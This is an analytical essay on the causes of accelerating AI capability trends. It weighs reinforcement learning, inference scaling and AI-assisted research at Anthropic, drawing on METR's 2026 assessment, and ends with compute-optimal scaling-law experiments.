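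This claim does more than restate the gap, because it concerns which tasks improved. But better programming data would produce the same pattern. Without a record of how much RL the model received, the claim is mostly an ad hoc adjustment that places the cause wherever the fitted break falls. It may still be right, so it deserves some probability, but the early break can't also count as evidence for it.

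Developers' training records could settle whether RL caused the acceleration, if they included the date of each model's RL training, the kinds of task, and the amount of computation. Developers could also test saved copies of their models from before the RL stage. If the pre-RL copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies on the old trend and the finished model on the new one, RL had already begun to raise the trend. If the pre-RL copy is on the new trend, something else raised it.

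Outsiders can't make this comparison. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) points out that OpenAI removed the absolute amounts of computation from its charts of o1's training, and that developers often keep such data confidential.

### A step that reasoning explains

Comparing closely related models comes closer to an experiment. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 and released R1 25 days after V3. On the ECI, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day. The version that reasons at length scores 144.8, and the other scores 139.0.

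The differences are 6.6 and 5.7 points, not far from the 4.7-point gap between Epoch's two lines in September 2024. The two models in each pair share most of their pre-training data, so that data can explain little of the difference. Better data or luck can't easily explain this step.

The pairs don't explain why reasoning models then improved faster. Extended to June 2026, the non-reasoning line lies about 18 points below the reasoning line. The original step accounts for only about a quarter of that gap, and the rest comes from the steeper slope. More RL, longer outputs, better base models or all three could have made the slope steeper.

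### How much of the gain comes from longer outputs?

Ord tried to separate the effects of RL and inference compute by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. For each of three benchmarks, he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it wrote. He used the plot to find the score it would get with as few tokens as the older model. He attributed the improvement at that length to RL (the "RL boost") and the rest to longer outputs.

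| Benchmark | RL boost at equal length | Gain from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest outputs were up to 30 times as long. Ord notes that the 92% share of the gain attributed to longer outputs depends partly on drawing a straight line near the bottom of a scale that can't go below zero. Using an S-shaped curve changes the share, but longer outputs still contribute most of the gain.

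An earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch suggested that each factor contributed about half. They compared the base model with the reasoning model when its reasoning was switched off. Ord explains that this comparison overstates the effect of RL, because the reasoning model still wrote about twice as much as the base model.

Ord's percentages describe where the gain appears, but they can't isolate an independent cause. Suppose the older model would have gained 2 points on MATH if Anthropic had let it write 30 times as much. RL alone would then add 6 points, length alone 2, and the two together 34. The other 26 points appear only with both. Ord assigns them to inference compute, but someone could equally assign them to RL, since the model couldn't have used the extra length without RL.

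The comparison also covers only one pair of models from one company. Ord wanted to compare successive generations of reasoning models, which would give more information about the slope of the trend. He couldn't do so from public data because each generation also includes improvements unrelated to RL.

### Ord and Greenblatt on rising costs

Whether longer outputs can keep driving progress depends on their cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord calculated what AI systems cost per hour of human work replaced by dividing the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the length of that horizon. If the task's cost rises faster than the horizon, the system becomes more expensive relative to a human, and this kind of progress must eventually stop being useful.

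Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against cost, in which human software engineers cost about $120 an hour. The AI systems cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical task length. Near their limits they cost far more, and o3 cost about $350 an hour on tasks at its full 1.5-hour horizon. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that unsustainable spending on inference partly drives METR's trend. He warned that the chart covered few models and that METR had apparently estimated OpenAI's prices from those of o1.

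Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, objected to counting all extra computation as inference scaling. A longer task also costs more when a person does it, because it takes more time. If an AI system's costs grow in the same proportion, it is using more computation because it is doing more work.

Suppose one model has a one-hour horizon and spends $10 on a task of that length, and its successor has a four-hour horizon. If the successor spends $40 on a four-hour task, the cost per human hour is still $10, and developers could repeat that improvement many times. If it spends $160, the cost per human hour rises to $40, and another fourfold rise would take it above the human rate of $120. Greenblatt counts only the second case as inference scaling. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first, sustainable kind, but he illustrated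 his argument with invented data and allowed for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In the discussion that followed, Ord pointed out that several of OpenAI's cost curves cross on METR's charts, so a newer model is cheaper for some task lengths and more expensive for others. Greenblatt replied that the charts show what a model has achieved if METR stops it early. GPT-5, for instance, may leave part of its work until the budget has nearly run out, which would make it look worse at low budgets than if it had been asked to work cheaply. Ord accepted the point.

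So the charts don't show which cause is right. A better test would set a budget for each model in advance, optimise the model for it, and compare model generations at the same fraction of human cost. If most of the growth in horizons remains, inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense was not the main cause.

One result already suggests that longer outputs don't account for all of the improvement in newer models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath. o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third. Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Longer outputs can't explain how GPT-5.2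 matched o4-mini's score, although costs at the frontier could still be rising.

### Becker's explanation and the breadth of progress

Becker's main explanation predicts slower growth on a more representative set of tasks. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this prediction, but RL could produce the same result if it only improves performance on the kinds of task developers train on. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that a shared measurement artefact could also explain the acceleration in both the ECI and METR's horizon.

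Becker's disagreement with the RL explanation is smaller than it seems, because he thinks RL probably did cause a step change on the kinds of tasks METR measures. He doubts that progress sped up as much on other tasks. He suggests that pre-training improves performance on nearly everything, while post-training speeds up progress further in fields that developers choose, such as software engineering.

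Becker expects AI to improve at similar rates in different fields, even where its current level is very uneven, which counts against the idea that progress elsewhere is much slower. His colleagues Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng estimated time horizons in several fields and, in his view, found strikingly similar growth rates, even though models were much worse at some tasks, such as operating a computer by looking at the screen. His working guess is that time horizons in most fields double every three to seven months, but that range includes both METR's old trend and its new one, so it cannot distinguish them. A much better test would use tasks that developers had not targeted, with results from both before and after 2024.

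His suggestion about harder tasks probably can't explain the 2024 break. Some of METR's longest tasks let a model check its score repeatedly, which suits AI systems. But o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of only 39 minutes in METR's original paper. An advantage on tasks that take many hours could make the trend steeper in 2026, but it would have had little effect in 2024.

### The predicted slowdown

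The proposed causes also differ in what they imply about the future, and Ord worked out the implications of RL scaling in detail. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain per tenfold increase was about half as large for RL, so multiplying RL compute by k raises the score about as much as multiplying inference compute by √k. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute therefore takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

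These increases in RL were feasible only because developers started with very little. If pre-training uses 1 unit of computation and RL uses 0.01, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 units to 1.1. Once RL uses as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord thought other leading developers were not far behind and expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before further increases in RL would greatly raise total computation.

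Epoch AI considers the data behind these estimates thin. The estimates come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better RL methods have probably improved the returns since. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. The boost could therefore last longer than Ord's calculation implies.

Soon after METR published its January 2026 figures, a LessWrong analyst used the same idea to forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable part of computing budgets, and that METR's time horizon would return to doubling about every seven months. The tasks in METR's suite became too short to test this, but the ECI can be used instead.

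The ECI showed no slowdown in the first half of 2026. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to estimate growth after April 2024 at about 15 points a year. The record then rose from 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June, the same rate of 15 points a year. If growth had returned to the non-reasoning rate at the start of 2026, the record would have reached only about 158. The last three models in Epoch's reasoning fit also lie slightly above its line, but they should lie below it if the boost from reasoning were fading.

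Progress then seemed to stop. In Epoch's September data, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 since 9 June. Claude Opus 5 came closest, scoring 161.6 in late July. By the end of August, the record was 2.5 points below the fitted line, so a forecaster who had predicted a slowdown could have claimed to be right.

The best score in Epoch's newer listing, however, is 173. The line from September doesn't reach 173 until March 2027, although its 90% interval for mid-November 2026 extends to 174. The two sets of scores come from different editions of the index, but the editions differ by only about a point for the best model available when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, so the change of edition probably doesn't explain most of the rise.

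The versions of the RL and inference explanations that predicted slower growth during 2026 therefore fit the evidence poorly. A slowdown in 2027 is still possible. Supporters of these explanations could also argue that the boost has faded but that something new, such as AI help with research, has replaced it. That argument needs its own evidence, because otherwise the claim of a temporary boost would be consistent with any growth rate.

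### What the comparison rules out

Chance is now the weakest explanation for the whole acceleration. Becker himself says it becomes less plausible as more data come in, and the ECI kept rising at the faster rate with models Epoch had not seen when it estimated that rate. Chance may still have affected the fitted break date, for example through GPT-4's high score in 2023.

Better data can't be the only cause of the acceleration, because models that share most of their training differ by about six points when one of them reasons at length. Better data and earlier RL are still good candidates to explain why non-reasoning models improved faster in 2024. Becker's account is still a plausible reason to doubt that the acceleration extends far beyond programming and mathematics, where some of the improvement was clearly real.

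Public data isn't enough to separate the effects of RL, long reasoning and greater inference compute. As Epoch AI notes, they arrived within the same few months, so timing doesn't distinguish them. They also mostly affect the same models and tasks, and much of the benefit appears only when they are combined. A forecaster can reasonably treat them as one factor when explaining 2024, but needs separate estimates for the years ahead, because a developer pays for additional RL training once, while longer outputs cost more every time someone uses the model.

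## Separating AI's own contribution from other causes at Anthropic

AI systems were too weak in 2024 for their help with research to explain that year's acceleration. Their help is a more plausible explanation for a later acceleration at Anthropic, whose models began to improve faster in late 2025. Anthropic tracks its progress with the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI includes internal benchmarks, so its points aren't equivalent to Epoch's, but analysts can look for a break in its slope in the same way. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and METR repeatedly estimated how much steeper the slope had become and assessed whether AI was responsible.

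### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

The first estimates came in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document Anthropic published with the model. The AECI slope after the break was 1.86 times the slope before it with one choice of break date and 4.28 times with another.

The difference can be this large when few models come after the break. Suppose a new model scores 10 points above the previous best. The same 10-point gain gives a new slope of 20 points a year if the analyst puts the break six months before the model's release, and 60 points a year if the analyst puts it two months before.

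Anthropic interviewed its researchers about the causes and credited human research rather than help from AI. The interviews provided evidence beyond the chart. But a researcher can truthfully describe an advance as a human idea even if AI tools cut the time needed to test it from a week to an afternoon. Asking where an idea came from doesn't show how long it would have taken to get it working without AI.

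Claude Opus 4.7 then returned to the old trend. This looked like evidence of a single jump, because if AI had doubled the pace of research, the next model should also have been above the trend. But the test was not clean, because Mythos and Opus are different families of models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on LessWrong, treats Mythos as having replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest family. A larger model can raise the best score at once without speeding up later research.

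### Anthropic's threshold and its own estimates

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold acceleration in AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for reaching it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by that point to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

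Anthropic's early evidence on this question was weak. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before that.

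METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report depended substantially on non-public material, such as internal evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

By August, Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this public statement with the private version of the same risk report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. METR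 calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

A figure of 1.97 with a wide margin of error barely indicates whether the true value is above or below two. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

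Anthropic kept revising its estimate of the acceleration in later system cards. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate was at least 1.5 times in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model. These figures come from different sets of models, so their order doesn't show that the acceleration was growing.

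### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Four METR researchers did the work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They published their conclusions on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

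The researchers saw scores for unreleased models, sample tasks, and the amounts the AI agents had spent on those tasks. Anthropic also gave them historical data on headcount, training compute in many domains, the efficiency of its training methods, and the AI speed-up each team reported. They held about 15 interviews and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject well. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic redacted for publication.

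In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. METR worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa explains that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it did not measure their abilities itself.

The data on unreleased models were the main addition to what outsiders already had. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. thezvi argues that the public models alone left open the possibility that Mythos was a one-time jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, and that the internal models rule this out.

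According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These assessors are therefore less likely to have found acceleration by reading ambiguous data to fit their expectations.

### How much steeper did the slope become?

In METR's main analysis, the AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the faster rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

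The interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times. An acceleration of 1.1 times would be hard to notice, so METR's more confident conclusion needs support from other evidence.

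Some of the disagreement is over whether the data contain a jump as well as a change of slope. dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the points quite well. The ratio became 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks for Mythos's help to affect research. These were visual fits to a published chart, with no penalty for adding the jump, so they show only that a jump is possible, not that including one explains the data better.

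| Analysis | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's fits with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's fit with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay's fit with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

The unreleased models also add less data than one would expect from their number. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. If each unreleased model and its public counterpart are versions of one pre-trained model, as dprkay supposes, they are not two separate tests of the trend.

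*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a ratio of 1.4 for the analysis that includes other developers' models. This may mean that Anthropic had been unusually slow before October 2025 and was catching up, in which case the 1.9 ratio exaggerates how much faster its research became. It may also mean that Anthropic sped up by about 1.9 times while the others sped up less, so including them lowers the ratio. METR listed the first possibility among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration.

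Anthropic's threshold is somewhat less sensitive to a slow starting period because it uses the fastest rate the company sustained, not its average. METR's subjective conclusion uses a fixed baseline period, from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic improved faster than its average for part of that period, progress could be twice METR's baseline and still less than twice the threshold's baseline.

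Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. This claim covers only well-specified tasks, and the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. Ramez Naam's estimates for OpenAI and Google put time horizons on real work far below those on benchmarks. METR also thought the AECI might understate progress, because its growth had sometimes been smaller than the growth in the models' effects on the world.

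### Why METR attributes most of it to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computation, but the earlier slope already includes the effect of computation growing at its usual rate.

This rules out one obvious alternative explanation, but not every explanation that involves computation. A developer can spend an unusually large share of its computation on one model and less on the next, which would produce a jump without a faster overall trend. METR's published statement covers only training computation, but Anthropic also needs computation to run experiments. More experiments could have produced better methods without AI doing any of the work.

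METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, and Brinsa gives the team's subjective estimate as roughly 80%. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

If the slope is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it contributed 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. At the same 80% share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to double the pace. Anthropic's threshold doesn't clearly require AI alone to do so, because it depends on whether overall progress has doubled and whether AI is a plausible cause.

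Hiring is another possible cause. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. But hiring explains a steeper slope only if it sped up or the new staff were unusually good, and the public version gives no figures for either.

Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. This argument works against a single breakthrough, which should raise capabilities only once, but is weaker against a new training method that developers can keep scaling up. Reasoning models have kept the Epoch Capabilities Index rising faster since 2024, so a year of faster progress is not by itself evidence of AI research assistance.

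### From a faster researcher to faster progress

Interviews and surveys at Anthropic also pointed to a large effect. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its own trial, developers had believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

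Even an accurate answer would not give the speed of progress directly. A researcher who finishes the code for an experiment in an hour still has to wait for the experiment to run. A simple way to allow for this is

progress = uplift^ε

where uplift is the factor by which AI raises researchers' output, progress is the resulting pace relative to the old one, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. If ε were 1, doubling everyone's output would double progress. The smaller ε is, the more progress depends on other things, such as computation for experiments.

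Greenblatt estimates ε at 0.40, so a fourfold uplift makes progress 4^0.40 = 1.74 times as fast. Remarks by Anthropic suggest that doubling the speed of progress would take about a 40-fold uplift. That corresponds to an ε of 0.19, since 40^0.19 ≈ 2, and a fourfold uplift would then make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, explains where such a number might come from. Capabilities improve through more training computation and better methods, which make each unit of computation more useful. Suppose computation and methods each contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while computation still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. If methods had been contributing two-thirds of growth, they would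 need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Finding better methods requires both labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour if computation doesn't grow faster. Improving methods three times as fast then takes nine times the labour. She is uncertain how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI, so she estimates an uplift of 4 to 9, equivalent to an ε between 0.50 and 0.32.

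Cotra then raises this to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement takes more work. An uplift of 10 corresponds to an ε of about 0.30. She notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported, but stresses that her estimate is very uncertain.

| Uplift reported by staff | Pace if ε = 0.40 | Pace if ε = 0.30 | Pace if ε = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
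| 4 times | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 times | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 12 times | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

With an uplift of 12, an ε of 0.40 puts Anthropic far past its threshold and an ε of 0.19 puts it well short, even if every survey answer is accepted. The agreement between the survey and METR's 1.9 is therefore weak evidence, because some value of ε would make almost any two such figures agree.

The survey answers may also not measure the uplift the formula needs, which covers everything a researcher does, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much more valuable than having ten times as many staff. People who answer a quick poll may be thinking mainly of the tasks they give to AI. If AI makes 80% of someone's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total uplift is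 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/12) = 3.75. That uplift gives a pace of 1.7 with an ε of 0.40 and 1.3 with an ε of 0.19.

Estimating AI's effect on progress from the amount of code merged requires a separate estimate of how useful the extra code is. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If useful output grew only with the cube root of the amount of code, productivity would have doubled, and progress would be 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. If every line were as useful as before, productivity would have risen eightfold, and progress would be 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast.

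A forecaster could make ε testable by estimating it once and holding it fixed. An uplift of 12 and a pace of 1.9 imply an ε of 0.26, if AI caused the whole acceleration. The earlier uplift of about 6 should then have produced a pace of 1.6. If staff later report an uplift of 24 and their answers mean the same as before, the pace should rise to about 2.3. A lag between better tools and better models, or the exhaustion of easy ideas, would complicate the comparison.

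### Did reinforcement learning simply arrive later at Anthropic?

The strongest published alternative to AI's own contribution is reasoning models, which probably caused much of the 2024 acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) broke down the Epoch Capabilities Index by company after METR published its report. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup that year but had a similar one in late 2025, which is visible in the public scores even without the AECI or the internal models.

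Each company therefore sped up once, and the leading score did not speed up twice to reach four times its original rate. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break couldn't be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to coding agents.

This explanation accounts for the size of Anthropic's break without a new cause. It fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since those models would already have had the benefit. It also makes the timing less puzzling, because AI assistance would have had to improve Anthropic's research well before October 2025 to affect models released then.

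Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore requires that reinforcement learning became large enough to change the slope only later, and outsiders don't have the training records to check this. METR did see internal data on reinforcement learning, and it ruled out faster growth in training computation. That finding counts against the explanation if it covers reinforcement learning separately, but it is weaker evidence if Anthropic moved existing computation from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

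If Anthropic's late adoption of reinforcement learning fully explains its speedup, OpenAI should not speed up again merely because its researchers use better AI tools. If AI assistance is the main cause, other developers with similar tools should speed up too, after allowing for when they adopted them. Epoch's leading score kept rising at its old rate in the first half of 2026, which supports nostalgebraist's view, though the much higher scores listed since then weaken that evidence. nostalgebraist also finds that Anthropic is now progressing faster than OpenAI, which catching up with OpenAI's method would not necessarily cause on its own.

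### Does AI deserve the credit?

The first of the five questions for a new factor is whether there is evidence for it apart from the gap, and for the AI explanation there is. Anthropic's engineers use AI for much of their work. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This is a specific way AI could speed up research, though trying more ideas does not guarantee finding more good ones.

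Timing is the weakest part of the case for AI's own contribution. Anthropic dates the first rise in code per engineer to 2025, when Claude began to run code itself, and a steeper rise to 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. The AECI break in October 2025 came before most of this increase. Improvements to pre-training also take the longest to reach a finished model, and dprkay guesses that they take perhaps three to six months longer than other improvements. METR accounts for the timing by attributing a large role to other causes in late 2025 and a larger role to AI later.

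That is plausible, but only if whatever started the acceleration weakened, or at least stopped contributing more, as AI took its place, and the two together produced a nearly straight line. dprkay suggests instead that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double the old one only recently. If so, the straight line averages over a period when AI's contribution was still growing. The data cover only a year and can't show which explanation is right.

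AI could have caused an acceleration of this size, but that hasn't been established. Depending on ε, an uplift of 12 can produce about two-thirds of the acceleration, all of it, or more. The same formula limits how much of the acceleration hiring could explain. If doubling the number of researchers had the same effect as an uplift of 2, it would make progress 1.3 times as fast with an ε of 0.40 and 1.14 times as fast with an ε of 0.19. So if ε is too low for AI to have doubled the pace of progress, it is also too low for a moderately larger staff to have done so.

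The AI explanation's other predictions are less settled. It implies that progress should speed up further as AI tools improve, and Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in its current view. Cotra's point about easy ideas also makes the AI explanation harder to refute. If uplift has to keep growing just to maintain a faster pace, a slope that stays at 1.9 would fit both AI assistance and most rival explanations.

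The public evidence makes it likely that AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, but it doesn't justify 80% rather than, say, 40%. METR's higher figure deserves extra weight because its researchers saw much more, but accepting it means trusting their judgement rather than following their argument.

### The evidence behind the redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. At least one competing explanation is also redacted; dprkay quotes a researcher whose preferred explanation reads only "[redacted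 non-AI factor]".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. That is a serious reason to withhold a training method, but it applies less obviously to headcount or to a figure for AI's share of the work.

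METR's independence has limits too. It accepts donations but no payment for this work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The assessment doesn't look lenient, since METR said publicly that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold the company had denied crossing. But outsiders can't tell whether the redacted evidence would lead another team to the same conclusion.

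McCandlish promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. Before that, on 10 November, Anthropic changed its position on the threshold in a filing for its planned share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as having determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. But outsiders are less able to check the decision in the filing, since it rests partly on models that Anthropic had not yet released.

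## Measuring suspected factors by experiment

METR could not rerun Anthropic's year without AI tools. But when the suspected factor is a training choice, researchers can train many small models that differ only in that choice and compare the results. Such experiments overturned a plausible explanation of why two teams disagreed about the best size for a model. They have also begun to separate "algorithmic progress" into its components. Forecasters had mostly calculated it as the progress left over after subtracting the effects of other factors.

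### Two laws for the size of a model

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the developer can train on.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to estimate the best way to split training computation (C) between model size and amount of text. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow as about C^0.5. With ten times the computation, a developer following Kaplan's law would make the model 5.4 times larger (10^0.73) and use 1.9 times as much text, while one following Hoffmann's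 would increase both by a factor of 3.2.

The two laws give very different optimal model sizes when extrapolated far. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Under Kaplan's law, the optimal size for that much computation is roughly 800 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 67 billion and outperformed larger models that had used a similar amount. By then, Kaplan's law had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024).

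Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate determines how much each update changes the model's parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this decay for runs of 131 billion tokens, but the runs that mattered for their law used far fewer, so the learning rate hardly fell during them. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule makes a model worse, which made their explanation plausible, but they had not measured how much the mismatch changed the law.

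### Changing one setting at a time

Porian and colleagues used more than 900 training runs to measure how the best model size grows with the computation budget. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. For each of 12 budgets, they found the size that predicted text best, then fitted a curve of the form C^a through those sizes, where C is the budget.

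They began by reproducing the old result with settings close to Kaplan's. Their target was 0.88, because Kaplan and colleagues had measured that exponent directly and reached 0.73 only after adjusting for an unsuitable batch size, the amount of text a model processes per update. The reproduction gave 0.84 and 0.86. Porian and colleagues then corrected one thing after another:

| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
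|---|---|---|
| Settings close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the cost of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Drop the decay, but tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted computation, which understated the total by about 10% for the larger models in Porian's set and 90% for the smallest. Because the percentage error shrank as models grew, it made the line too steep, whereas a constant percentage error would have shifted the line without changing its slope.

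The warm-up is an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues made it 3,000 updates long, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. The smallest models should have finished training at around that point, so they needed extra text to get past the warm-up. This made the best amount of text look too high at small compute budgets and seem to grow slowly as budgets rose, which left more of the extra computation for larger models.

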